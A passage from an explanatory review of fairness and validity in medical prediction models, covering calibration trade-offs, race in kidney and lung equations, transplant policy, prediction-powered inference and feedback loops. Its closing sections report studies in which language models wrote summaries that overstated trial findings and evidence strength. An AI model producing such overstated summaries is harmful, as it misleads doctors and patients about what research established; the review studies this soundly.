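A model can therefore meet all the requirements only if the groups have the same prevalence or its predictions are perfect. Even with equal prevalence, a model that meets them may not be useful, since it could do so by giving everyone the same score. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a model can come close to meeting them all only if the groups have nearly the same prevalence or its predictions are nearly perfect. The result also applies to doctors who estimate risks in their heads.

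According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), earlier research had shown that when prevalence differs between groups, an imperfect but informative model can meet at most one of three criteria: equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) shows that if developers remove all demographic information from a model's internal representation, the model cannot be calibrated in each group when prevalence differs. This may help explain why the chest X-ray models with smaller gaps in missed disease tended to have less even calibration.

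A more accurate model reduces the conflict. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, considered models that are calibrated for the population as a whole and proved that

miscalibration + imbalance = average squared error × (share of the ill who are in A − share of the healthy who are in A)

Miscalibration here is a weighted sum of the differences in illness between groups at each score. Imbalance is a weighted sum of the differences in average score between groups, calculated separately for ill and healthy patients. If groups A and B in the table are equally large, A contains 80% of the ill patients and 46% of the healthy ones, so the right side is about 0.34 times the squared error. Halving the squared error halves the total. A correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only exchange one kind of unfairness for the other, and one that reduces accuracy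 increases the total. Differences in opposite directions cancel out, though, so the total can be small even when individual differences are large.

### What should a model equalise?

The argument for calibration is that doctors use scores to make treatment decisions. If a score of 20% means a 20% risk in one group and a 30% risk in another, a doctor who applies the same rule to everyone will undertreat the second group. A doctor who knows about the difference has a reason to treat patients with the same score differently depending on their group.

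The argument for equal error rates is that people with the same illness have the same claim to have it detected. If a model misses a woman's cancer, she is no better off for belonging to a group in which cancer is rarer. Elzayn and Goldin call this principle horizontal equity, meaning that people who are alike in the relevant respect should be treated alike.

Equal selection rates are harder to defend in medicine, because groups often differ in need. Inviting men and women to breast screening at the same rate would be wasteful. A difference in selection is still worth investigating when it has no known medical reason, or when doctors may have underdiagnosed one group. Calibration does not protect against underdiagnosis, because a model can be perfectly calibrated to faulty records, as the care-management score was to costs. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) adds that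 calibration by group itself treats groups differently, because it ties each group's average score to that group's recorded prevalence.

Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, hold that the choice of measure depends on the clinical use and the kind of disparity in question. This seems right. A patient deciding whether to take a daily drug needs the estimated risk to match the actual risk, so calibration matters most. If a positive screening result leads only to a harmless scan, missed cases are the main danger and equal sensitivity across groups is a better goal. It also matters whether being flagged brings a benefit, such as a place in a care programme, or a burden, such as an unwanted psychiatric assessment.

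An unchanged model can also stop meeting some of these definitions when the patient population changes. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers a disease that becomes more common in one group but otherwise looks the same. If the model's error rates were equal across groups, they stay equal, but its selection rates and predictive values may not.

A hospital can use calibrated scores and equalise sensitivity by setting a separate cut-off for each group. Two patients with the same estimated risk may then receive different decisions because of their group, which calibration was meant to prevent.

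### Making one group worse off

A model can also achieve equality by performing worse for the group it serves best. Suppose a lung cancer model detects 90% of cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients. Lowering the cut-off for Black patients raises their detection rate to 80%, but lowering it further would cause too many false alarms. The developers could close the remaining gap by raising the cut-off for white patients until their detection rate falls to 80%. For every 1,000 white patients with cancer, the model would miss 100 more, and it would find no additional cancers in Black patients.

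Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, use a similar example to criticise this practice, which they call levelling down. They argue that it follows from how developers usually define the problem. Developers require two groups to have the same sensitivity without specifying what it should be, then choose the most accurate model that meets this requirement. Changing the predictions about which the model is least confident reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have such predictions. The most accurate solution therefore tends to raise sensitivity in one group and lower it in the other.

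Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example for Fairlearn, a popular software toolkit, and found that it narrowed the gap between men and women partly by worsening results for the better-off group. The example uses census data, but they also cite a computer vision study in which most fairness methods reduced average sensitivity for every group. Developers often report only the size of the gap, so such a loss would look like progress.

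Their alternative is to set a minimum, such as a sensitivity of at least 85% in every group, and to improve results for any group below it. This avoids needless harm, but someone still has to choose the minimum and decide how many false alarms are acceptable in return. Large gaps between groups can also remain even when every group meets the minimum.

The levelling-down objection applies only when one group's loss does nothing for the other. If a programme has 100 places, giving ten to sicker patients from one group takes those ten from other people, so the question is who has the stronger claim. Some philosophers value equality for its own sake and might see some good even in levelling down, but few think equality is the only value. A missed cancer can be fatal, so it is hard to see what would justify making detection worse for one group without helping the other.

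### Using an imperfect model in an unequal system

Hospitals often have to compare an imperfect model with the unequal care they already provide. *The Permissibility of Biased AI in a Biased World* (Muyskens, Ballantyne and colleagues, 2024) discusses software from Singapore that checks retinal photographs for eye damage caused by diabetes. It detected 100% of cases needing referral in Chinese patients, 99.3% in Indian patients and 97.1% in Malay patients. Malays were already at a disadvantage. They make up at least 20% of Singapore's diabetic patients and tend to have less well-controlled diabetes, but accounted for only 7.3% of referrals to specialists.

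Muyskens and colleagues argue that a hospital may use a biased model if it reduces the influence of existing biases, or if its benefits are large enough and reach every group, even unevenly. Whether the software meets the first condition depends on why Malay patients receive so few referrals. If the people who grade the images often miss disease in Malay patients, software that detects 97% of it would greatly reduce the disparity. Muyskens and colleagues doubt this explanation because the images are anonymous. If Malay patients attend screening less often, perhaps because they cannot afford time off work, the software would not remove the cause, and the Malay share of referrals would fall slightly, to 7.1%.

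The case for the second condition is uncertain. Muyskens and colleagues estimate that the software would detect 7 percentage points more of the disease in Malay patients who attend, but they compare it with a low-end human sensitivity of 90%. Elsewhere they describe the software and humans as roughly equally sensitive. If so, Malay patients would benefit mainly from cheaper and faster screening, and only if the health service used the savings to reach more of them. They do recommend introducing the software alongside efforts to make screening more accessible.

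Their argument is persuasive when the gap is about three points and the alternative is no better for anyone. It is weaker for the skin-cancer classifier, whose sensitivity differs by 20 points between light and dark skin. Even if dark-skinned patients were better off with the classifier than without it, the unequal benefit is much harder to excuse because the manufacturer knew of a better, affordable lamp.

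### Race in the kidney equation

The clearest practical test of the conflict between treating patients alike and being accurate for each group has come from equations for estimating kidney function, which predate modern AI. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate, the volume of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Measuring it directly is laborious, so laboratories usually estimate it from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that builds up when the kidneys fail.

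Studies in the 1990s found higher creatinine levels in Black participants, and researchers attributed this to greater average muscle mass. Equations for estimating kidney function therefore raised the estimate for Black patients, by about 16% to 21% according to Oza (2026), in *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants*. HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates* calls the muscle-mass explanation a misconception and stereotype.

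An adjustment of this size could delay a transplant. According to CU Anschutz, the University of Colorado's medical campus, patients in the United States who are not yet on dialysis need an estimate below 20 to gain priority on the waiting list. Suppose a white patient and a Black patient have the same age, sex and creatinine level, and the white patient's estimate is 18. A 16% increase raises the Black patient's estimate to 20.9, so only the white patient starts accumulating waiting time.

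In July 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on the use of race. *Kidney Function Assessment in African American Patients* recounts that the task force recommended that all American laboratories adopt the 2021 CKD-EPI creatinine equation, which researchers had refitted without race. Refitting the equation gives different estimates from deleting its race adjustment. Suppose that at a certain creatinine level, true kidney function averages 50 in non-Black patients and 58 in Black patients. Deleting the adjustment would give everyone an estimate of 50. If a quarter of the data come from Black patients, refitting would give everyone 52, which is 2 too high for non-Black patients and 6 too low for Black patients.

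*CYSTATIN C*, a review of kidney monitoring in people with diabetes, reports that the new equation slightly overestimates kidney function in non-Black people and underestimates it in Black people. The review also notes that the European federation of clinical laboratories still supports the older 2009 equation, with its separate values for Black patients deleted.

### Is race a useful stand-in?

Critics of the adjustment object that race is a poor measure of whatever affects creatinine. If muscle mass is what matters, a slight Black patient gets a correction they do not need, while a muscular white patient who needs one does not get it. The old equations also divided everyone into two categories, with no suitable value for a person of mixed ancestry. Medical Xpress (2024) reports that the American Medical Association has called for an end to the misuse of race in clinical algorithms, including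 as a proxy for genetic or biological ancestry.

The main counterargument is that removing even a crude predictor makes the estimates less accurate if nothing better replaces it. An estimate that is too low can lead doctors to diagnose kidney disease in a healthy person or to withhold a useful drug. In the invented example, refitting lowers Black patients' estimates by about 10% and raises other patients' by 4%. If doctors avoid a drug when the estimate is below 30, a Black patient whose estimate falls from 32 to 29 loses access to it, while a white patient whose estimate rises from 29 to just over 30 becomes eligible, perhaps wrongly.

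The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) says in a toolkit for hospitals that individual care should rely on the most relevant evidence-based factors instead of broad racial categories. This is good advice when such factors are available. For kidneys, one is cystatin C, a protein whose level in the blood depends much less on muscle.

*Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a large English study of adults with moderate kidney disease, compared estimates of kidney function with direct measurements. The 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black people than in white people, but the study found no evidence of an ethnic difference for any equation that included cystatin C. Removing the Black adjustment from older equations did not significantly reduce their accuracy in Black people, although this does not prove that the two versions are equally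 accurate. An American review, *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US*, found that equations combining creatinine and cystatin C had the same average bias, −1.8 units, in Black and non-Black participants. The figure for Black participants was less certain (range −6.1 to 2.6).

These results suggest that much of the conflict comes from relying on creatinine alone. Elzayn and Goldin point out that the impossibility result for yes-or-no outcomes does not automatically apply to a continuous quantity like filtration rate, so it doesn't prove that doctors must choose between a race term and unequal accuracy. Where cystatin C tests are available, the argument for keeping the race term is weak. Where they are not, removing it makes estimates less accurate for some patients, and doctors have to weigh that against the delays the old adjustment caused.

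A patient may also differ from the people whose data were used to develop an equation in ways other than race. According to *GFR Evaluation Among Patients with Cancer*, the studies behind the newer equations typically left out people with cancer, whose treatment can depend on an accurate estimate of kidney function.

### What happened to transplants

Black patients had already lost waiting time under the old equation, and changing the equation could not by itself restore it. *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American transplant system, barred equations containing race from 27 July 2022. A second policy, which took effect on 5 January 2023, required hospitals to search Black candidates' records for earlier results that would have qualified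 them without the race adjustment, and to backdate their waiting time.

In March 2026 Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published a study of 181,314 transplant candidates, 31% of them Black. HealthDay (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received extra waiting time by June 2025. The median gain was 1.7 years, a large share of the average wait, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) puts at three to five years. The gains totaled 51,061 years, a mean of about 2.4 per candidate, so some candidates must have gained much more than the median.

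When the policy began, transplants among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings. Among all other candidates, the change was 0.6 per 1,000 and not statistically significant. A general change in the transplant system would probably have affected everyone, so it is a less likely explanation for the rise. Rates then declined slightly in both groups, by 0.10 per 1,000 listings a month, so the decline does not show that Black candidates were losing their relative gain. The chief medical officer of the American Kidney Fund told HCPLive that the flattening was to be expected because the policy had now made up for a past wrong.

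Some other patients may have lost a place in the queue even though there was no measurable loss for them as a group. A kidney can go to only one person, so moving some candidates forward must move others back unless the supply grows. Khazanchi told Oza that more kidneys had become available in those years, which may explain why no loss was measured. Even if some people did wait longer, the policy would not be levelling down, because its purpose was to restore places that candidates had lost under a faulty rule.

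Backdating also helped some Black patients more than others, because hospitals needed old laboratory results to show that a patient would have qualified earlier. People who had seldom seen a doctor, or whose kidneys failed suddenly, were less likely to have these results. Khazanchi acknowledged that the policy might worsen this inequality.

Changing the equation alone may have had little effect on earlier stages of care. Stanford Health Policy's *Removing Race Adjustment in Chronic Kidney Disease Care* describes an analysis of more than 547,000 adults at Stanford's hospitals and clinics, which dropped the race adjustment in December 2021. Nearly two years later, referrals and visits to kidney specialists had not changed for Black patients or for patients overall. This result comes from one health system and may not hold nationally. A plausible reason for the contrast with transplants is that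 doctors consider many things when deciding on a referral, while the waiting list uses a fixed threshold, so a small change in estimated kidney function can decide whether a patient qualifies.

### Lung function and the position in late 2026

Lung tests raise the same dispute. A spirometer measures how much air a person can breathe out, and software compares the result with the amount expected for someone of the same age, sex and height. Race-adjusted equations lower the expected amount for Black patients. Suppose a Black man breathes out 2.8 litres. His result is 70% of an expected 4 litres, but if the adjustment lowers the expected amount to 3.5 litres, his result is 80% and he may appear healthy.

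If the difference in average lung capacity comes partly from polluted air, poor housing or hazardous work, the adjustment treats the damage as normal for Black patients. Race is then a poor stand-in for exposure, because exposure varies widely within every racial group. If some of the difference has a harmless cause, such as body proportions, removing the adjustment will label some healthy people as ill. Oza notes that compensation for lung damage can depend on these tests, so a lower score may help a worker's claim, but it could also rule a patient out of surgery or a physically demanding job.

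Hospitals have removed race adjustments from lung tests at different speeds. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that a group of health systems around Philadelphia had made their tests race-neutral. DiMe found that five of the eight New York institutions that had chosen to work on lung tests were still planning the change in 2024.

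By late 2026 American medicine was moving away from race adjustments but had not abandoned them. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), published in November, describes a growing number of specialties and institutions making the change. McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026) reports that adoption of even the race-free kidney equation was still uneven in October. Oza reported in March that dozens of other tools still used race. The California Health Care Foundation says progress is slow partly because clinicians, software vendors, specialty societies and insurers each control only part of the process.

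In June 2026 the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and several pharmacy organisations called for the 2021 equation to replace the Cockcroft-Gault equation in drug dosing. Pharmacists have used Cockcroft-Gault to adjust doses for nearly five decades, though its developers based it on 249 white men. Like the 2021 equation, it does not include race, so the case for replacing it rests mainly on accuracy. After the switch, the 2021 equation's remaining errors, which run in opposite directions for Black and non-Black patients, would also affect dosing decisions.

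### Newborn survival and the doctor's race

Statistical bias can also affect the evidence people use to argue that care is unjust. In 2020 Brad Greenwood and colleagues published a study of newborn deaths in Florida. Black newborns died more often than white ones, but the gap was about half as large when the doctor in charge of the baby's care was Black. The University of Minnesota, where one of the researchers worked, announced that a reduction of this size would mean about 1,400 fewer deaths a year nationally. Medical Brief reports that the Association of American Medical Colleges and 45 other organisations cited the study in a legal brief, which called a Black doctor "tantamount to a miracle drug" for high-risk Black newborns.

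In 2024 George Borjas and Robert VerBruggen reanalysed the same data on 1.8 million births from 1992 to 2015. The original study adjusted for 65 common health conditions, but none was a single indicator of very low birth weight (under 1,500 grams). Babies this small account for about half of infant deaths. They made up 3.4% of Black newborns with white doctors and 1.4% of those with Black doctors.

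A difference like this can produce a large gap in deaths even if the doctor's race has no effect. Suppose that, whoever treats them, 200 in 1,000 very small babies die and 2 in 1,000 other babies die. The death rate among Black newborns would then be 8.7 per 1,000 with white doctors and 4.8 per 1,000 with Black doctors. The gap would be due to confounding, as in the old association between coffee and pancreatic cancer.

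When Borjas and VerBruggen adjusted for very low birth weight, the estimated benefit of having a Black doctor shrank substantially and was often no longer statistically significant. The adjustment is sound because a doctor who takes over after the birth cannot have affected the baby's birth weight. Medical Brief reported that no measurable difference remained, which somewhat overstates the results, since they are compatible with a smaller benefit. Other research provides stronger evidence for other advantages of having a doctor of the same race. *Exploring the role of racial/ethnic patient–physician concordance*, a systematic review, found the most consistent evidence for better communication, trust and satisfaction, though much of it came from studies that cannot establish cause and effect.

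The reanalysis does not show that Black newborns receive fair care. If poverty or poor care during pregnancy makes very low birth weight more common among Black babies, the injustice begins before the newborn's doctor is involved. A study of that injustice should not adjust for birth weight, because that would remove part of the harm it is trying to measure.

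## What happens to research that uses model outputs as data?

The studies of newborn deaths relied on facts that hospital staff had recorded in a form researchers could count. Much other information about patients is in free-text notes or images. Researchers can now use a model to extract it and analyse the outputs as if they were measurements. They also use models to find participants for trials and to summarise published studies. A model's errors can therefore distort research findings even if no doctor uses the model to treat a patient.

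### A false difference between two groups

Suppose a disease affects 10% of people in each of two groups, A and B. Researchers who don't know this use a model to identify cases in the records of 10,000 people from each group. The model's specificity is 98% in both groups, but its sensitivity is 90% in A and 60% in B, perhaps because most of its training records resembled group A's.

| | Group A | Group B |
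|---|---|---|
| Ill | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill and flagged | 900 | 600 |
| Healthy and flagged | 180 | 180 |
| Share of the group flagged | 10.8% | 7.8% |

The estimated risk ratio (the frequency in B divided by the frequency in A) is 0.72, when the true value is 1. Its 95% confidence interval is 0.66 to 0.79, so the result looks conclusive. A health service that relied on this result might open fewer clinics for group B.

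The error is differential misclassification, as with the scales that read heavy for only one group in the obesity trial described by Shenson and colleagues. The model's output has less construct validity in group B than in group A, so a comparison of the two groups loses internal validity.

The same model can also hide a real difference. If the disease affected 15% of group B, the model would flag 10.7% of the group, almost the same share as in group A, and the researchers would miss that the risk in B is 50% higher.

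The comparison could still mislead even if error rates were equal in both groups. With a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 98% in each group, true frequencies of 10% and 20% would appear as 7.8% and 13.6%. False positives would reduce the ratio between them from 2 to 1.74.

Randomisation doesn't remove the problem from a trial that uses the model to count cases. Suppose a drug halves the risk from 10% to 5% in both A and B, preventing five cases per 100 people. With the original error rates, the trial would show 4.4 cases prevented per 100 people in A and 2.9 in B. A doctor might conclude that the drug works less well in B, but the results differ because the model misses more cases there, including cases the drug would have prevented.

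### Correcting the count

If *p* is the true frequency of the disease, the share of people the model flags is

observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For group A this is 0.088/0.88, and for group B it is 0.058/0.58. Both equal 10%, and the risk ratio returns to 1.

The correction works only if researchers know the error rates in each group. Using A's sensitivity for both groups would give 10% in A and 6.6% in B, and B's figure would be further from the truth than the uncorrected 7.8%. Using the average sensitivity of 75% would give 12.1% and 7.9%. Both corrections would make the comparison between the groups worse. They give the same risk ratio, 0.66, because any correction that treats the groups alike divides both figures by the same number.

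Researchers can estimate the error rates by having experts check a random sample of records from each group without seeing the model's answers. The sample has to include people the model did not flag, to avoid verification bias, and it has to be fairly large. Of 200 random records from group B, only about 20 will belong to people with the disease. If the model flagged 12 of these, its sensitivity could plausibly be between 39% and 78%, and the corrected frequency between 8% and 16%.

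Shenson and colleagues write that researchers typically cannot correct for biased data. Misclassification by a model is a partial exception, because experts can still check the original records. But they can find only what the records contain. If doctors never diagnosed the disease in some members of group B, or a faulty oximeter reading hid it, the corrected figure will still be too low.

### Prediction-powered inference

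Checking every record would make the model unnecessary, and using only the checked records would waste the rest. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, set out a general way to combine a few checked answers with many unchecked predictions. For an average, the estimate is

estimate = average prediction in the unchecked cases − average of (prediction − truth) in the checked cases

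The second term measures how far the model's errors shift the average. In group B, the model flags 7.8% of people when 10% are ill, so the average of (prediction − truth) is −2.2 percentage points. Subtracting it restores 10%. The researchers don't need separate estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Angelopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that the formula for an average is an old one from survey sampling. They extended the idea to many other quantities, including medians and regression coefficients, and to any model, however opaque.

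The approximate 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[variance of (prediction − truth)/n + variance of predictions/N]

Here *n* is the number of checked cases and *N* the number of unchecked ones. With 500 checked and 10,000 unchecked records from each group, the margin is 1.6 percentage points in A and 2.2 in B. With only the 500 checked records, it would be 2.6 in both. The model's weaker performance in group B no longer creates a false difference between the groups, but it leaves the researchers less certain of the estimate for B. They can reduce that uncertainty by checking more of B's records.

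Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on real datasets after hiding most of the known answers. One test examined whether certain chemical changes to proteins are more common in regions without a fixed structure, a question an earlier study had answered using structures predicted by the AI system AlphaFold. Treating those predictions as facts substantially overestimated the association and gave a confidence interval that was far too narrow. The researchers instead estimated the frequency of unstructured regions separately for protein sites with and without the change, corrected each estimate, and combined the two. They needed 316 checked cases to establish the association, compared with 799 without predictions. The reduction was smaller in an analysis of health insurance, from 6,653 checked cases to 5,569.

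In the basic version, the guarantee holds only if the checked and unchecked cases are random samples from the same population. If experts checked only the short, clear notes, researchers would underestimate the model's errors in the long, confusing ones. Extended versions of the method allow some differences between the samples, but researchers have to know what those differences are.

The model must also be independent of the data, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) stresses that the method's validity depends on this. If the model was trained on the checked records, a form of leakage, it will make unusually few errors on them and the correction will be too small. When no separately trained model exists, researchers can set aside some checked records for training, but that leaves fewer for the correction. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023)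 developed a version that uses the checked records for both purposes and found it consistently more precise than setting some aside.

A poor model does not bias the estimate, but under the original formula it can make it less precise than an estimate from the checked records alone. If the model's sensitivity in group B were 30% and its specificity 90%, the margin of error would be 3.6 points, compared with 2.6 without the model. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adjusting the weight given to the predictions, to zero if necessary, so the estimate is essentially never less precise than one from the checked records alone.

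No version of prediction-powered inference can remove a bias that the experts share, because the formula treats their answers as the truth. The method protects a study's internal validity against the model's errors, but researchers are still responsible for the construct validity of the experts' answers.

### Finding participants for trials

Clinical trials also rarely use random samples. They enrol whoever meets the entry criteria, hears about the trial and agrees to take part. Software that searches records for eligible patients adds another selection step, because it can miss some of them. If 1,000 people in each group are eligible for a trial, the model from the earlier example will find 900 in A and 600 in B. Even if everyone it finds joins, group B will make up 40% of the participants instead of half.

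Staff usually check the patients whom such software flags, so they can discard the false alarms, but they don't see the patients it misses. A hospital that judges the software by how many patients it enrols, or how quickly, could be satisfied with a tool that overlooks much of one group.

The patients it finds in group B may also differ from those it misses. Suppose half of the eligible patients in B are severely ill, and the model finds 90% of them because their notes are long and detailed. It finds only 30% of the mildly ill, so its overall sensitivity is still 60%. Three-quarters of the participants from B will then be severely ill. If the treatment prevents 10 deaths per 100 severely ill patients and 2 per 100 mildly ill ones, the measured benefit in group B will be 8 per 100, but the benefit across all eligible patients in B is 6 per 100. Recruiting more people from B with the same software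 would not correct this error.

Random assignment still protects the trial's internal validity, but not its external validity, because the average result no longer describes everyone who was eligible. The software can also be unjust to the people it overlooks, because they lose the chance of a new treatment. This can be so even when the treatment works equally well for everyone and the trial's estimate is sound.

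### When predictions change outcomes

A model used in care can also alter research data indirectly. Doctors act on its predictions, their actions change what happens to patients, and hospitals record the results. Later researchers and developers learn from those records.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with terminal cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour grows, and keeps the treatment for patients with the better outlook, whose tumours grow slowly. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would have benefited.

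Suppose half the patients have fast-growing tumours. When everyone received radiotherapy, 60% of patients with slow-growing tumours and 40% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Without it, survival among patients with fast-growing tumours falls to 20%. The model's AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the two groups' outcomes are now further apart. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would see an improvement while 20 more patients in every 100 with fast-growing tumours died within six months.

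van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this is a general risk. They considered a model that divides patients into two groups, at a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. If the treatment harms neither group and the hospital now gives it only to patients with a good predicted outcome, the AUC cannot fall. The change is harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and the patients who lose the treatment would have benefited. If the hospital used to treat no one, the same rise in AUC can be a sign of success.

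The reverse can happen when doctors treat the patients at highest risk. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, give the example of a model that predicts dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. If doctors respond with fluids and drugs that prevent it, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. The model looks less accurate as treatment improves, so a hospital might abandon a useful tool.

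Checking a model's calibration after deployment cannot show whether it helped or harmed patients. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicts 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survive, so the check would reveal a change. It would also find a change if doctors had prevented deaths. van Amsterdam and colleagues showed that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either treatment did not change or the change made no difference to outcomes. They derived this for a simple setting and for models meant to guide treatment. A model that only helps a family prepare for a likely death can stay calibrated and still be useful.

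Retraining on the new records can make a harmful loop worse. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a model that gives a transplant patient with severe lung failure a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machines for patients with at least a 10% chance, so the patient does not receive one and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts a 0% chance of survival, and the records contain no treated patients whose survival could show that the prediction is wrong.

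### A simulation of retraining

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, simulated how successful predictions affect later models, using 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston. They trained a model to predict death, assumed that doctors had used it in the next period, and changed some of the deaths it had predicted to survivals. They then retrained the model on the altered records, which now included patients who had looked close to death but survived, with nothing to show that an alert had led doctors to save them.

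The preprint *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022) shows that, with sensitivity fixed at 90%, the model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity in relative terms after one retraining. The largest loss, from 44% to 27%, occurred when only 5% of the model's correct alerts prevented a death. At that setting, specificity averaged 48% over all the retrainings, compared with 60% for models whose alerts nobody had acted on.

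The loss is surprisingly large for so few prevented deaths, and another assumption may explain part of it. The simulation also turned 1% of the survivors whom the model had correctly rated as low-risk into deaths, to represent patients whom staff neglected because of the rating. If 100 of 1,000 patients would have died, a model with 90% sensitivity and 44% specificity would flag 90 of them and rate 396 of the 900 survivors as low-risk. The simulation would then turn four or five deaths into survivals and about four survivals into deaths. Deaths among patients who look healthy are hard to predict, and a model that has to catch 90% of all deaths must lower its cut-off to find them, which produces more false alarms.

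Using a model can also affect the data for a different outcome. In another simulation, doctors first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, which can lead to death. Vaid and colleagues then built a model to predict mortality, and its specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. When hospitals used both models at once, acting on one prediction changed the patient's condition and could make the other prediction out of date. This reduced effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

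The researchers tried adding a variable that showed whether doctors had acted on a prediction. They also tried leaving patients out of the training data if their doctors had done so. Both methods helped, but neither fully restored performance. Leaving patients out also creates selection bias, because doctors act mainly on predictions for the sickest. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less weight to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced. This would weaken the feedback loop, but it would also cause some selection bias, though less than leaving patients out. All three methods require hospitals to record when a model made a prediction and what doctors did in response.

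The simulations did not cover differences between groups, but a model that performs worse for one group could affect later research in the same way. Suppose 20% of patients in both groups would die without extra care. A model flags 90% of these patients in group A and 60% in group B, and extra care saves half of those flagged. Mortality falls to 11% in A and 14% in B. A researcher who studies the records ten years later will find a real, correctly measured difference in deaths and may look for its cause in the patients' biology or behaviour. The model's use is then an unrecorded confounder that threatens the study's internal validity. Feedback also threatens external validity over time, because a link between a test result and death that held before the model was introduced may not hold afterwards.

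### Summaries that claim more than the study did

Models can also distort research after a study is finished. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries broadened claims by dropping the limits on whom they cover, changing the past tense to the present, or turning a finding into a recommendation. For example, one trial found that two doses of the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people receiving certain other treatments or none. LLaMA 3.3 described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with type 2 diabetes.

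Of 100 medical journal abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad claim of these kinds. The table gives the share of summaries with such a claim, both for a simple request and for one that included an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

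Asking for accuracy made the problem worse in most models, and Peters and Chin-Yee do not know why. Using the least random setting for a model's wording reduced the odds of a broad claim by 76%.

For 100 full articles, they also compared several models' summaries with those written for doctors by experts in *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad claim were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. If 30% of the experts' summaries had contained such a claim, for instance, about 68% of the models' would have, which is just over twice the share, not nearly five times.

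These figures measure how far summaries depart from the original wording, and a departure is not always a mistake. Changing "did not result in" to "does not" may mislead no one, and the researchers did not judge whether the evidence supported the broader claims. The dulaglutide summary is more serious because it drops the dose, the comparison and the time limit, and adds a general statement about safety. Such a summary threatens external validity by presenting a result for particular patients as true of people the trial did not include.

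### Tests of newer models

The models in that study date from March 2025 or earlier, and later tests have had mixed results. In *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering*, GPT-5 often distinguished well between strong and weak study designs but frequently overstated the strength of the evidence. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade in place helps people with muscular dystrophy, it answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though its response mentioned that no randomised trials existed. This error concerns internal validity, because the answer treats studies that cannot establish an effect as if they had established one.

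In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers. Unsupported claims were the main fault in all three. Giving the models access to a structured database of published research raised an automatic faithfulness score by about 0.01, a statistically significant but very small gain.

Models do better at reporting specific facts. In *Trial Files*, Zorcic, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) used OpenAI models to summarise trials for a doctors' newsletter. With the instruction "Summarize this abstract", 45% of summaries gave the correct sample size. With a list of the details to include, 85% did, and the share that described the patients correctly rose from 92% to 98%. In 30 summaries from late 2025, the researchers found no invented or incorrect statements about the patients and two about the comparison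 group. With so few summaries, finding no errors about the patients is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

Differences in the instructions and the measure probably explain the contrast with the failed requests for accuracy. Zorcic and colleagues told the model exactly what to report and counted a missing detail as an error. They did not check whether the conclusions were too broad, so a summary with the correct sample size could still overstate what the trial established.

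Another study, *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts*, tested GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 on an agreed set of recommendations for knee rehabilitation. The result is encouraging, but the recommendations were already worded as general advice, so the models had little room to broaden them in the way Peters and Chin-Yee measured.

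Combining many studies is harder for language models than summarising one. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* found that models were accurate at extracting data from trials and spotting errors, but unreliable at writing guidance from several sources. Their predictions of an update to a lymphoma guideline, made before its publication, were at most 40% accurate, although the underlying trial data were already public.

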